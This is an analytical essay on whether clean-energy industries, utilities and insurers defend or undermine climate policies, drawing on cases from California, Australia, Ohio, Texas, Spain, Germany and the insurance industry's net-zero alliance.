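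The proposition lost by 61.6% to 38.4%, on a day when Republicans won a landslide in Congress.

Biber attributes at least 30% of the winning side's money to people and firms with a clear link to the clean technology industry, and considers this a low estimate because many donors did not state their affiliation. About $3 million came from two venture capitalists, John Doerr and Vinod Khosla, and their families. Another $5 million came from Thomas Steyer and his wife. Steyer had made his fortune running a hedge fund, so the industry's share depends on how one classifies him. Individuals of all kinds gave around 60% of the total, and environmental organisations were among the largest donors. Much of the money came from a few very rich people, some of whom had also invested in clean technology, rather than from companies acting together to protect their revenue.

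The timing also makes it hard to credit the industry's money with the result. Most of it arrived in late September and early October, but a poll at the start of July already showed the proposition losing by 48% to 36%. A separate series of polls does show a swing around the time the money arrived, from 40% in favour and 38% against in September to 37% and 48% in October, but that October margin is almost the same as the July one.

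Biber's *Cultivating a Green Political Landscape* puts more weight on the businesses that stayed out. No major business interest within California was willing to support Proposition 23, it argues, partly because many had already adjusted to the state's energy laws or gained from them. On this account, the earlier policies helped more by leaving the oil companies short of allies than by creating new lobbyists. The clean technology industry also gave the campaign against the proposition its best argument. Supporters had said the proposition would save jobs. The NRDC, one of the environmental groups fighting it, replied in *opponents prop 23 forge mighty coalition* that it would destroy tens of thousands of clean technology jobs.

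Party loyalty explains a lot of the vote on Proposition 23. Across California's counties, support for the Democratic candidate for governor predicted opposition to the proposition far better than anything else Biber tested. A county's renewable energy production had no relationship with its vote.

Still, the proposition lost in several counties where registered Republicans outnumbered Democrats, including Placer, where 48% of registered voters were Republicans and 29% were Democrats. Californians also do not reliably vote for the environment. On the same day, they rejected a vehicle fee to pay for state parks and passed a measure limiting government fees, which environmental groups had opposed.

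It is also unclear how much of this industry's support for climate policy came from the policy itself. *Silicon Valley Goes Green* argues that political mobilisation by Silicon Valley was the crucial factor in creating California's climate rules. If so, some of the interests that defended AB 32 in 2010 had already supported it before it became law and had helped to produce it.

### Australia: one hostile government, three policies

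In Australia, three climate policies faced the same hostile government at about the same time, with different outcomes. A Labor government introduced a carbon price in July 2012, starting at A$23 a tonne. It also set up the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public lender with A$10 billion for low-carbon projects. The third policy, the Renewable Energy Target, dated from 2001. It worked like a renewable portfolio standard and required 41,000 gigawatt-hours a year from large renewable power plants by 2020.

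The target had created the most businesses. Wind developers, their lenders and many solar installers relied on it, and a related scheme had subsidised solar panels for more than a million households. Few firms had yet built a business around the carbon price, which was only 14 months old when Labor lost power.

Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the September 2013 election after promising to abolish both the carbon price and the Clean Energy Finance Corporation. It told voters that ending the carbon price would save the average household A$550 a year. The coalition then ordered a review of the renewable target, which recommended closing the scheme for large plants to new projects or sharply limiting its growth. The Clean Energy Council, the renewable energy industry's trade association, campaigned to keep the target.

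Australia's Senate repealed the carbon price in July 2014 by 39 votes to 32. It had twice rejected bills to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned lender, which survived. The renewable energy target also survived, but in May 2015 the government and Labor agreed to cut it by about a fifth, to 33,000 gigawatt-hours, and parliament passed the change in June.

The policies with identifiable beneficiaries survived and the one with scattered beneficiaries did not. This seems to fit the theory, but the composition of the Senate explains much of it. From July 2014 the government held 33 of the 76 seats and Labor and the Greens held 35, so the government needed six of the other eight senators to pass a bill that Labor and the Greens opposed. Three of the eight belonged to the party of Clive Palmer, a mining magnate. In June 2014 Palmer appeared beside Al Gore, the former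 US vice-president, and announced that his senators would vote to repeal the carbon price but would protect the lender and the target.

Palmer's decision was so important because of the seat count, but that doesn't explain why he treated the policies differently. His own nickel refinery had to pay the carbon price, so he had an incumbent's financial reason to oppose it. Neither the lender nor the target threatened him in the same way, and it is hard to credit wind and solar firms with his choice. The lender is an especially poor example of a policy saved by its beneficiaries, because it had been lending for barely a year and had relatively few borrowers. It also expected to earn its money back, so closing it would have saved the government little.

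The industry's influence is easier to see in the fight over the target. After Palmer ruled out helping to cut it, the government needed Labor's votes, and Labor would not accept the deeper cuts that ministers wanted. Investment in large projects had almost stopped because nobody knew what the target would be, so the Clean Energy Council itself proposed a compromise of 33,500 gigawatt-hours, close to the final figure. The industry was strong enough to stop the target from collapsing, but the government had frozen its business for more than a year without being able to change the law, and the industry accepted a smaller target to end the uncertainty.

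### The United States: chemical makers and refrigerants

Hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in air conditioners and refrigerators, came into wide use because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons do not destroy it, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A 2016 amendment to the protocol committed countries that ratified it to phase them down.

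Honeywell and Chemours, two established American chemical companies, had made earlier generations of refrigerants and had developed and patented replacements that warm the climate much less. The replacements cost more than hydrofluorocarbons, so their sales depended heavily on regulation. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned hydrofluorocarbons from some uses, and the two companies could expect to sell the replacements.

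Two rival manufacturers, Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, challenged the ban. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled largely in their favour, finding that the agency could not use that part of the law to make companies replace hydrofluorocarbons they had already adopted. Honeywell and Chemours, which had joined the case to defend the regulation, asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, but it declined. The Trump administration did not send the 2016 amendment to the Senate for ratification.

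The two companies and the air-conditioning industry then turned to Congress. Air-conditioner manufacturers had to redesign their equipment anyway to sell it abroad, and they wanted a single national timetable because California and other states had begun to write their own rules. The main sponsors of the resulting bill were John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where Honeywell made its new refrigerant, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters. The US Chamber of Commerce, which often opposes climate regulation, also supported the bill.

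In December 2020 Congress, including a Republican-controlled Senate, passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act as part of a large spending bill. President Trump signed it despite his hostility to climate policy. The act was one of the most significant American climate laws in years and requires an 85% cut in the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons by 2036.

Company lobbying probably mattered more here than in California or Australia. Republican sponsors had little reason to take up the subject apart from what the firms offered, which was jobs in the sponsors' states and protection from cheap imports. The act also limits supply through allowances. The EPA gave most of these to existing producers and importers, which partly protected them from new competitors.

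But conditions for passing the bill were unusually favourable. Oil and coal companies lost almost nothing, so the most powerful opponents of climate policy had no reason to fight it. The cost to consumers was small and hard to notice. The bill also passed as part of a package of government funding and pandemic relief that few legislators wanted to block. The lobby's success against two rival chemical manufacturers therefore does not show that it could defeat the oil industry.

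### Four laws in three states

Single cases like these often get attention because the green side won, and the scholars who write about them are often looking for an industry's influence. In *Building Winning Climate Coalitions*, Trachtman, Inal and Meckling asked a more open-ended question about which groups mattered. They studied Colorado, Illinois and New York, three large states where Democrats won full control of the government in 2018 and then passed ambitious climate laws. Between March 2022 and November 2023 they interviewed 32 people involved in four of those laws, and they also drew on local news reports.

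Researchers found that the clean energy industry played a smaller part than environmental groups, unions and electric utilities. In Illinois, an alliance of environmental and community organisations did much of the work on the Climate and Equitable Jobs Act of 2021. One of its lobbyists recalled that the environmental side had about 15 lobbyists, where it would once have had three against 50. Unions needed a deal because the owner of the state's struggling nuclear plants had threatened to close some of them. Wind and solar developers concentrated on the renewable portfolio standard and other provisions that affected them directly. They also worried that the law's labour standards would reduce their profits.

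Changes of position among the older energy companies mattered more. Colorado's largest utility, Xcel, supported a 2019 law requiring utilities to cut emissions by 80% by 2030 because it expected to recover its costs and benefit from the new renewable plants. In New York, Consolidated Edison, which sold mostly electricity, broadly supported the state's 2019 climate law, while National Grid, which had a large gas business, fought it. Industrial unions mostly stayed neutral after winning provisions on jobs. Fossil fuel interests were not united against any of the four laws, and Trachtman and colleagues think all four would probably have failed if they had been.

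These compromises weakened the policies. Illinois dropped measures to replace gas heating in buildings, partly to avoid a fight with gas utilities, and gave a large municipal coal plant more time to close. Colorado exempted its coal-heavy rural cooperatives.

The study probably understates the industry's importance somewhat. More than half of the interviewees came from environmental groups, who probably remember their own contribution best, and very few came from clean energy companies. All four laws in the study passed, so there are no defeats to compare them with, although earlier bills had failed in each state. The study also looks at how new laws pass rather than how old ones survive. A wind developer may care much more about preventing the repeal of the law that pays for its turbines than about passing another climate law.

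Leippold and colleagues found that generators relying more on renewables did not lobby more for climate policy. Trachtman and colleagues suggest this is partly because Democratic climate laws now often come with union and community requirements that raise developers' costs. They expect clean energy firms to matter more in less liberal states, where the groups behind those requirements are weaker.

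The German fight of 1997 and the American refrigerant law of 2020 offer some support for that idea, since in both cases businesses won over conservative politicians who might have ignored an environmental group. But much of the business support came from engineering and chemical companies that had added a green product to an older business, so these cases are weaker evidence for what wind and solar firms could do by themselves.

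## Cases in which incumbents or costs cut the policy back

In 2008 Ohio's legislature voted, with only one member against, to make electricity suppliers buy more renewable power. In 2014 Ohio became the first state to freeze such a requirement, according to DSIRE, a database of American energy policies. In 2019 it cut the target by about a third. The law had brought solar factories and wind developers to the state, but they could not prevent either change.

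### What the utilities failed to foresee

The political scientist Leah Stokes tries to explain such reversals in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), a book about Ohio, Texas, Kansas and Arizona. She read thousands of pages of regulatory proceedings and interviewed 108 people between 2013 and 2018, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Energy Policy*. She argues that legislators and energy companies often do not know what a new law will do, and calls this uncertainty the "fog of enactment". In the Niskanen Center's *When and where can climate policy succeed*, she said that Congress often neglects provisions that turn out to be important while focusing on ones that matter little.

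A law's effects are hardest to predict when the policy is new and technical and several levels of government share responsibility for it, according to the Breakthrough Institute's book review *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*. Early renewable portfolio standards met all of these conditions. This uncertainty can help a green law pass, because a utility that expects to lose little will spend little to stop it. In 1990, German utilities underestimated how much they would lose from such a law.

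As the law takes effect, utilities find out what it costs them, and utilities in other states can learn from the states that adopted it early. Stokes found that utilities and conservative groups organised across state lines to attack the standards, a stage she calls "organized combat". The law's beneficiaries therefore have to become strong enough to defend it before its opponents understand what they are losing.

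The Breakthrough Institute's reviewer thought Stokes divided the two sides too neatly. Some utilities set clean energy targets beyond what state law required, and others supported state standards that rewarded their struggling nuclear plants. Her account best fits utilities whose power stations lose value when renewables grow, such as FirstEnergy in Ohio.

### Ohio from 2008 to House Bill 6

Coal supplied 85% of Ohio's electricity when Governor Ted Strickland, a Democrat, proposed the 2008 law. WOSU's *25% generation by 2025* (2025) recounts that the leaders of the state's main manufacturing association and of the AFL-CIO, the union federation, stood beside him when he announced it. At least half of the renewable power had to come from Ohio. By 2010 the state ranked second in the country in solar manufacturing, and in 2011 its utilities were meeting or exceeding the requirement.

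The law's target of 25% of power by 2025 covered "advanced" as well as renewable sources, as Borchers notes in a trade magazine. Renewables had to supply only half of that, or 12.5%, though people often describe the full 25% as a renewable target.

FirstEnergy is a poor example of the fog of enactment, because it opposed the bill from the start and lost. Strickland thought this might have been the company's first defeat in the state legislature. Its stake then grew, because most of its generation was coal and nuclear, and hydraulic fracturing soon brought large amounts of cheap gas onto the market while renewables were also becoming cheaper. According to Strickland, almost immediately after he lost the 2010 election to John Kasich, a Republican, FirstEnergy began pressing legislators to reverse the mandates.

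An Ohio bill to repeal the whole requirement failed. In 2012 the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, adopted a model bill against renewable standards. *Coming Clean in Ohio*, by the environmental law organisation Earthjustice, gives the council a key role in the freeze that Kasich signed in June 2014. The Ohio General Assembly passed the freeze as *Substitute Senate Bill Number 310* (2014), and all 18 sponsors were Republicans. The law halted the rise in the targets for two years and ended the rule on buying from within Ohio. It also required regulators to have the cost of the mandates shown on customers' bills, which removed the low visibility that normally protects a portfolio standard.

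A late amendment to a 2014 budget bill probably did more damage, nearly tripling the distance that wind turbines had to keep from property lines. Mark Shanahan, an energy official under Strickland, estimated that investors abandoned $5 billion to $7 billion of wind farms as a result, mostly in rural counties. These farms would have paid rent and taxes in places that elect Republicans. Aklin and Urpelainen's model predicts this tactic, in which a government hostile to renewable energy keeps the industry from gaining future defenders.

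Some companies still supported the standard. In October 2016 nine of them, including Whirlpool, Nestlé and Gap, urged legislators to restore it, according to Mondaq's *Ohio corporations pushing for reinstatement of renewable energy requirements*. Kasich vetoed a bill that would have weakened the standard further, and its targets began to rise again in 2017, with the final deadline moved to 2027. But the nine companies were mostly electricity customers in other industries and would have easily survived repeal.

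Ohio enacted House Bill 6 in July 2019. The law required electricity customers to pay $150 million a year from 2021 through 2027 to support two nuclear plants with ties to FirstEnergy (O'Donnell, Pirik and Vorys, *Ohio Enacts Sweeping Energy Legislation*). It also lowered the state's renewable energy standard and abolished it after 2026. The law offered $20 million a year to six solar projects, so part of the solar industry stood to gain from it even though it ended the renewable requirement.

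FirstEnergy later admitted funding a $60 million bribery scheme run by Larry Householder, who used the money to elect allies, become speaker of the Ohio House and pass the bill. He then ran what the Associated Press' *Jury can't reach verdict in corruption trial of 2 ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026) calls a "dirty-tricks campaign" to stop citizens from overturning the law in a referendum. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the lobbyist Matt Borges gave a Republican operative a $15,000 cheque for information on how many signatures the referendum campaign had collected.

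The nuclear payments alone would have come to $1.05 billion over seven years, so the scheme cost less than six cents for every dollar of those payments. FirstEnergy was an extreme case of Olson's privileged group because it was a single company.

A federal jury convicted Householder and Borges in 2023, and Householder is serving 20 years in prison. FirstEnergy paid $230 million to settle the federal case. In March 2026 a state jury could not agree on whether two of its former executives had bribed the incoming chairman of Ohio's utility regulator with a $4.3 million payment. A grand jury indicted them again in June, as WVXU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026) reported. Their lawyers say the money was meant for the chairman's clients and that he stole it.

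Bribery on this scale might have beaten a strong green lobby as well as a weak one, so House Bill 6 alone is poor evidence of the industry's strength. The aftermath is better evidence, because the incumbents lost their subsidies after the scandal but nobody in Ohio was strong enough to restore the old renewable standard. Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021. A law of May 2025 ended House Bill 6's coal subsidies (Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, *Governor DeWine Signs House Bill 15, Marking a Win for Ohio Consumers*) and closed the solar fund (Dickinson Wright, *Ohio House Bill 15 Changes Ohio's Energy Landscape*). But a fact sheet that the Clean Air Task Force (2025) updated in December 2025 still gives the reduced renewable target of 8.5%.

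### Texas, where the industry was bigger

Texas adopted its renewable standard in 1999, in a law that also opened its electricity market to competition. Developers met the targets years early and kept building, because the state had strong wind, cheap land and new transmission lines. Wind and solar now supply roughly 30% of electricity in Texas, compared with about 5% from renewables in Ohio. In 2023 legislators voted to phase out the standard, which had long since stopped affecting what developers built.

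In 2015, wind companies in Kansas accepted a law that made the state's renewable energy standard voluntary, and in return legislators dropped a proposed tax on wind power. The companies no longer earned much from the standard, and the tax would have cost them money every year.

In 2025 the Texas Senate passed three bills that would have hurt the industry far more than losing the standard. One would have required special permits for wind and solar projects and kept turbines 3,000 feet from neighbouring property, although oil pump jacks only have to be 200 feet away. Another would have required developers to match each new unit of wind or solar capacity with one of dispatchable capacity, from plants that operators can turn on at will, or to buy credits. The third would have made existing wind and solar farms buy backup power or pay a penalty.

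Of the 126 people who registered to speak at the hearing on the permit bill, 103 were against it, according to Inside Climate News' *Bills That Could Have Hurt Renewable Energy Die in Texas Legislature*. A rancher with a wind farm told senators that small counties without oil and gas needed the tax revenue. The Texas Oil and Gas Association opposed the backup-power measure because some of its members run their operations on wind and solar power. The Senate nevertheless passed the permit bill 22 to 9, pv magazine reported.

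All three bills died in the Texas House State Affairs Committee without a hearing, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The House also had a Republican majority, so Republicans stopped them.

The renewable industry was not the only reason the three anti-renewable bills failed in Texas in 2025. The state's grid manager expects electricity demand to nearly double within six years, and turbines for new gas plants are scarce. Texas Impact's *UWF Climate Policy Paper* (2026) attributes the bills' failure to this shortage as well as to the growth of renewables and batteries. Committees also block many bills. Two of the three were new versions of bills that had failed in 2023, according to The Hill's *Anti-renewable bills die quietly in GOP-controlled Texas Legislature*, and Inside Climate News reported that the 2025 versions got further. As the industry spread into the outskirts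 of cities, it gained local opponents as well as allies. In the same session, legislators added $5 billion to a loan fund for power plants that excludes renewable companies, according to The Texas Tribune's *Lawmakers passed bills this session to boost the state power grid* (2025).

Texan firms also had an easier case to make than firms defending a subsidy, because they were asking the state to leave them alone. This cost customers nothing and let the firms appeal to property rights and free markets. Ohio's renewable companies, by contrast, needed legislators to keep forcing utilities to buy their product. Texas is therefore good evidence that a large industry can protect its market, but much weaker evidence that it can protect a policy that costs money.

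### Spain's bill for solar power

In 2007 Spain began guaranteeing solar plants up to 44 euro cents a kilowatt-hour for 25 years. Power then sold for about 4 to 6 cents. The government had planned for about 370 megawatts of solar capacity by 2010. Developers nearly reached that within months, and the rules then gave them a year before the guaranteed price fell. In 2008 they hurried to build about 2,700 megawatts, roughly two-fifths of the solar capacity installed worldwide that year.

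A megawatt of solar panels in Spain produces about 1,600 megawatt-hours a year. At a subsidy of around €400 per megawatt-hour, Spain had committed to paying about €1.7 billion a year for the plants built in 2008, or more than €40 billion over 25 years. Payments to solar plants rose from about €0.2 billion in 2007 to €2.6 billion in 2009, when solar supplied little more than 2% of the country's electricity.

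Most households did not see this cost on their bills. Since the early 2000s, Spanish governments had held electricity prices below the cost of the system and treated the gap as a debt that customers would repay later. This "tariff deficit" had many causes besides solar power and reached about €26 billion by the end of 2012. For years the big utilities carried much of the debt on their books. Hiding the cost from voters therefore gave the utilities and the finance ministry a reason to attack the subsidies, just as the financial crisis was depleting public funds.

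Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver describe this kind of process in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015). Self-undermining feedback, in their account, occurs when a policy's own effects make a major change of direction more likely over time. They identify three ways it can happen:

- The policy imposes losses that organised groups did not expect. Spain's utilities fit this description, and so do the American utilities in Stokes's book.
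- Politicians exploit voters' dislike of losses by drawing attention to what the policy costs them.
- New alternatives appear, so replacing the policy looks less risky. Many governments dropped fixed tariffs after auctions showed that developers would build for less.

Spain cut its support for renewable power in stages between 2008 and 2013. In 2008 it lowered the guaranteed price for new solar plants by about a quarter and capped how many could qualify each year, and construction almost stopped in 2009. In December 2010 a Socialist government limited the hours for which existing plants could claim the guaranteed price, expecting to save €2.2 billion over three years. A conservative government suspended support for new renewable plants in January 2012. In July 2013 it abolished the guaranteed prices, even for plants already running, and replaced them with a "reasonable return" of about 7.4%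 a year before tax, counting what each plant had already earned. That reform aimed to close a yearly gap of €4.5 billion in the electricity system, with power companies of all kinds bearing €2.7 billion.

Spain's solar farm owners had a strong reason to fight the cuts, since they had borrowed against 25 years of income. But they were easy to exploit, because a solar farm cannot move abroad and, once built, costs so little to run that its owner will keep it going at a much lower price. Most of the developers and installers who might have joined the fight had gone out of business after 2008, because the first cut had removed their market. The government therefore, in effect, faced each part of the coalition separately.

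Foreign owners did better in arbitration than in politics. They filed about 50 claims against Spain under the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement that protects energy investors. Tribunals awarded them more than €1 billion, much of which Spain has contested. Spanish owners, including tens of thousands of small savers, could not use the treaty.

### Germany's solar factories close

Germany's subsidies spread solar power, but its big solar manufacturers failed or left the business. Germans installed more than 7,000 megawatts of solar panels in each year from 2010 to 2012. Many came from Chinese manufacturers, whose large new factories and generous credit from state banks helped push panel prices down by more than half in those years. Q-Cells, the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008, filed for insolvency in April 2012. Bosch gave up solar manufacturing in 2013 after losing about €2.4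 billion, and SolarWorld, the last big German producer, became insolvent in 2017.

While they lasted, the factories still won the solar industry some political support. When ministers proposed cutting the guaranteed price for power from new solar systems by 20 to 30% or more in early 2012, the upper house of parliament, which represents the states, blocked the bill by a two-thirds majority. Conservative-led governments in eastern states with solar factories joined in opposing it. The compromise in June improved the terms for some rooftop systems but kept most of the cuts. It also said that new solar plants would get no guaranteed price once capacity reached 52,000 megawatts.

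Part of the cut reflected cheaper panels rather than a defeat for the industry, since the old prices paid for solar power would have given investors a windfall. Customers also paid for renewable power through a separate surcharge, which rose from about 2 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 6.2 cents in 2014. At the 2014 rate, a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year paid about €220 before tax. Falling wholesale prices and exemptions for heavy industry caused part of the increase, but solar power got much of the blame.

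The closure of German solar factories made the surcharge on electricity bills harder to defend, because critics could say that German households were paying for Chinese jobs. Solar employment roughly halved between 2011 and 2013. More than a million Germans owned solar systems, but the 2012 law left their guaranteed payments unchanged, so they had little reason to campaign for future buyers to get the same terms. That left the campaigning mainly to the many small installation firms. New installations fell below 2,000 megawatts in 2014.

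Support for solar power outlasted the factories, though. In 2020 parliament abolished the 52,000-megawatt limit shortly before Germany reached it. By then solar was cheap and popular, and few domestic manufacturers remained to lobby for it.

### Solar firms on opposite sides

In 2011 SolarWorld's American subsidiary asked the US government for duties on Chinese panels, and in 2012 the company led a similar complaint in the European Union. Installers in both markets formed opposing alliances to keep panels cheap. The United States imposed duties in 2012, and the EU agreed a minimum price with Chinese producers in 2013.

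The American dispute resumed in 2017, when SolarWorld's subsidiary and another failing manufacturer, Suniva, asked for protection against imports from all countries. The Solar Energy Industries Association, which represents installers and developers as well as manufacturers, campaigned against the request. President Trump imposed a 30% tariff in January 2018. Both sides had spent money and political favours that they could have used against fossil fuel companies, and politicians who wanted to help the solar industry had to favour one part of it at the expense of another.

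Rooftop solar causes a different split over net metering, which credits households at the full retail price for surplus power they send to the grid. If that price is 15 cents a unit and the utility could have bought the same power for 5 cents, the utility loses 10 cents on each unit and recovers it from other customers, many of them poorer than those with solar panels. The Breakthrough Institute notes that conservatives and libertarians who dislike regulated utilities have joined the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in defending net metering. Utilities, consumer advocates and low-income communities have often opposed it.

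In 2022 California's regulators cut the payment for power exported from rooftop solar panels by about three-quarters for new customers. Utilities, their workers' unions and consumer advocates had all argued for a reduction. Utilities may own solar farms, which usually produce power more cheaply than rooftops do, so both utilities and rooftop solar companies can claim to be defending clean energy.

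But division does not always lead to defeat. Nevada's regulators cut these payments for both existing and new customers in December 2015, and the large rooftop solar companies stopped selling there. Angry customers campaigned alongside the companies, and in 2017 legislators from both parties restored most of the credit. Owners who had thought their contracts were safe became activists when regulators threatened those contracts, though similar activism had not been enough in Spain.

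### Conditions for survival

These cases suggest five conditions that help a green industry defend a policy, but each has a counterexample.

| Condition | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The industry is large relative to incumbents when the attack comes | Texas in 2025 | Spain, one of the world's largest solar markets in 2008 |
| It provides local jobs | Eastern German states resisted the solar cuts of 2012 | Ohio's solar factories did not prevent the 2014 freeze |
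| Customers or taxpayers do not see a large cost | Texas, where firms defended access to the market | Spain, where a hidden cost became a debt |
| Its firms want the same thing | German wind firms and their suppliers in 1997 | Congress extended the US solar tax credit in 2015 despite the dispute over tariffs |
| More than one party supports it | Nevada's legislature in 2017 | Ohio's nearly unanimous vote of 2008 did not last |

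The Ohio case suggests that bipartisan support has to come from continuing interests, such as rents and tax revenue in Republican counties, and that a past vote for the original law is a poor substitute. Spain's experience suggests that a larger industry helps protect the policy only if the cost of supporting it grows more slowly than the industry's influence.

Scholars knew about some of these conditions before the policies failed. Olson's 1965 work implied that the size and concentration of each side's stake would matter, and Pierson discussed in 1993 how the visibility of a policy's effects influences people's response to it. Researchers in this field recognized the importance of keeping factories at home, unity between manufacturers and installers, and lasting support in both parties mainly after the failures. Even for size and cost, nobody had said in advance how large Ohio's industry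 needed to be or how big a bill Spain could tolerate.

With five conditions and only a few cases, one can explain almost any result afterwards by choosing the condition that fits. A fairer test would use a policy fight that began after scholars had identified all five, such as the 2025 fight over federal clean energy credits.

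## Why insurers have been weaker allies than expected

Renewable energy firms have to grow before they can match the fossil fuel lobby, but insurers were already big. Mother Jones (2005) put the insurance industry's revenue at $3 trillion a year, three times that of the oil industry, and reported that global warming was already hurting insurers' profits. Since the early 1990s, environmentalists have hoped that insurers would use their size against oil and coal companies, but insurers mostly have not done so.

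People who call insurers natural allies often confuse two businesses. Some insurers cover wind and solar farms against storms, broken equipment and lost income. Banks usually require this cover before they lend, so insurers sell more of it when a subsidy gets more wind farms built. When the Inflation Reduction Act let developers sell their tax credits for cash, insurers found another market in covering the buyers in case the tax authority rejected the credits. Like the verifiers in the European carbon market, these insurers have customers because of a policy. But this work is often a small part of a large company's business. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), lists renewable energy with rocket launches and cyber risks among the unusual things it covers (Munich Re 2023).

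Environmentalists tried to recruit property insurers and their reinsurers, which pay for damage from storms, floods and fires. Climate policy did not create these companies' market, and their claims rise with climate damage whatever governments do. They would gain from climate policy as the general public would, through smaller future losses.

### Greenpeace tries to build a counter-lobby

In 1973, Munich Re became the first company in the industry to suggest that climate change might threaten insurers, according to *Insurance and Climate Change* (Phelan, Holley and colleagues, 2020). The subject became more pressing after a run of expensive storms that began in 1987 and included Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Jeremy Leggett, the scientific director of Greenpeace's climate campaign, saw an opportunity to create a "counter-lobby" that would become as important as the coal and oil group, according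 to the Irish Times' *Vagueness is credo of High Priest of the Carbon Club*.

In *Climate Change and the Insurance Industry*, Leggett (1993) gave insurers three options. They could carry on as before and hope the bad years would pass. They could protect themselves with higher deductibles, more realistic prices and selective withdrawal of cover. Or they could lobby for deep cuts in emissions, as the fossil fuel industry was lobbying against them. Leggett thought self-protection would help only temporarily, because the planet would keep warming. He also wanted insurers to move their investments out of fossil fuels and into solar power and energy efficiency.

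He had some success. In 1995 he brought insurance executives to a press briefing at the UN climate conference in Berlin, and he later said that industry leaders in five cities had told him climate change could bankrupt the industry. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) started an insurance initiative the same year, and its members called for early and substantial emissions cuts at the 1996 climate talks in Geneva.

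But insurers were already protecting themselves. *Business backlash on global warming* (Painter 1992) reported that a Swiss company was considering special premiums for coastal property. British insurers, which had paid heavily for houses that cracked when the clay beneath them dried out, began charging more for houses built on clay. By 2002, according to a news story republished by IATP (2002), insurance companies were warning that they would exclude claims for floods and storms caused by global warming, leaving governments, businesses and individuals to pay.

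In *Risky Business*, the political scientist Matthew Paterson (2001) argues that insurers disappointed environmentalists partly because of the constraints and opportunities of the insurance business, but that much of the reason was environmentalists' simplistic understanding of insurers' power. Environmentalists had based their hopes heavily on the industry's size. But by Olson's logic, an industry's total revenue is a poor guide to how hard its firms will lobby, and insurers also had a cheaper way to protect themselves.

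Phelan and colleagues classify most of what insurers have done about climate change as adaptation or weak mitigation, such as car insurance that costs less for people who drive less. One review found 1,148 climate actions by 378 organisations in 2012, but Phelan and colleagues cite a critic who called an earlier count "tiny" in an industry with tens of thousands of firms.

### Why an insurer raises its prices instead

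Most property insurance contracts last one year. In a later blog post, *We don’t discuss the question anymore of, ‘Is there climate change’*, Leggett gives this as one reason for what he calls the reinsurers' "ineffectual journey". A property insurer can change its price or terms at the next renewal, whereas a solar farm's owner may depend on the same climate policy for 20 years.

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 coastal houses and pays average claims of $1,000 a house each year. It charges 20% more than that, or $1,200, which leaves $20 million a year before its other costs. Over 20 years, climate change raises the average claim to $1,500. If the insurer adds the same 20%, it charges $1,800 and keeps $300 a house. Even if a fifth of its customers leave, it keeps $24 million a year, $4 million more than before.

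Suppose a climate law would have held the average claim to $1,450. The insurer would then save $4 million a year on the remaining 80,000 houses. A campaign that raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point would therefore be worth at most $40,000 a year to the insurer, and not until decades later. It would actually be worth less, because the law would also cut rival insurers' claims, and competition would pass most of the saving on to customers.

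The insurer is in trouble only if it cannot raise its price. If the state caps premiums at $1,400, the insurer loses $100 on every house and will probably stop renewing policies. Getting the cap lifted would be worth $24 million a year, starting at the next renewal. This gives the insurer a strong reason to lobby about premium regulation rather than emissions.

Insurers can also pass some of their risk to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest and a share of the premiums, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens within the bond's term, usually about three years. Phelan and colleagues describe Paterson's argument that tools like these and better forecasts of the next year's weather made climate change look manageable to the industry.

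Leaving a region can be difficult for insurers. Phelan and colleagues point out that repeatedly entering and leaving a market damages an insurer's reputation for reliability, and that regulators want people to have access to cover. But insurers can tighten their policies without leaving. S&P Global (2025) found from filings in key US states that insurers were rewriting their homeowners' policies to deal with climate risks.

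Insurers also make money from fossil fuels. They cover oil rigs and coal plants, and they invest in the companies that own them. In 2014 they managed about $29 trillion, including money they invested for others, which was roughly a third of all assets under management worldwide. If a law shrank the oil industry, some insurers would lose customers and investment income straight away, while any reduction in storm claims would come much later.

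In the long run this may hurt the industry as a whole. Günther Thallinger, a board member of the German insurer Allianz, has warned that buyers cannot get a mortgage on a house nobody will insure, so climate change could cause a credit crisis. Insurers would then lose business that they could not win back by raising prices. But Olson's free-rider problem is especially severe here, since everyone on earth would share the benefit of preventing such a crisis.

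### The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

In 2021, eight large European companies founded the UNEP-sponsored Net-Zero Insurance Alliance. Atlas Magazine's *Munich Re quits Net-Zero Insurance Alliance* (2023) names them as AXA, Allianz, Aviva, Generali, Munich Re, Scor, Swiss Re and Zurich. Members promised to cut the emissions associated with the business they insured to net zero by 2050, and had to set targets and report on them every year. By March 2023 the alliance had 30 members with about 15% of the world's insurance premiums, according to Sheehan's *Munich Re quits Net-Zero Insurance Alliance* (2023).

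Munich Re left that month. Its chief executive said insurers could do so little together without "material antitrust risks" that the company would do better to pursue its climate goals alone. Zurich and Hannover Re left soon after.

Twenty-three Republican state attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members on 16 May to demand documents. The Utah Attorney General (2023), who led the effort with Louisiana's attorney general, said they were concerned about antitrust law and about laws against changing insurance terms for reasons unrelated to risk or cost. Swiss Re left within a week. Rives and Barrett (2023) reported that more than a dozen companies in total left within about three weeks, although the Biden administration's antitrust enforcers had not taken a position.

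State officials could frighten these companies because the states, not the federal government, regulate insurance in the United States. Jessop (2024), in *Global Insurers’ Climate Alliance Relaunches After Member Exodus*, gives this as the reason the alliance was more vulnerable than similar groups of banks and investors. Leaving also had little downside. A company could keep its own climate targets, as Munich Re did, and no longer had to worry about a lawsuit over collusion.

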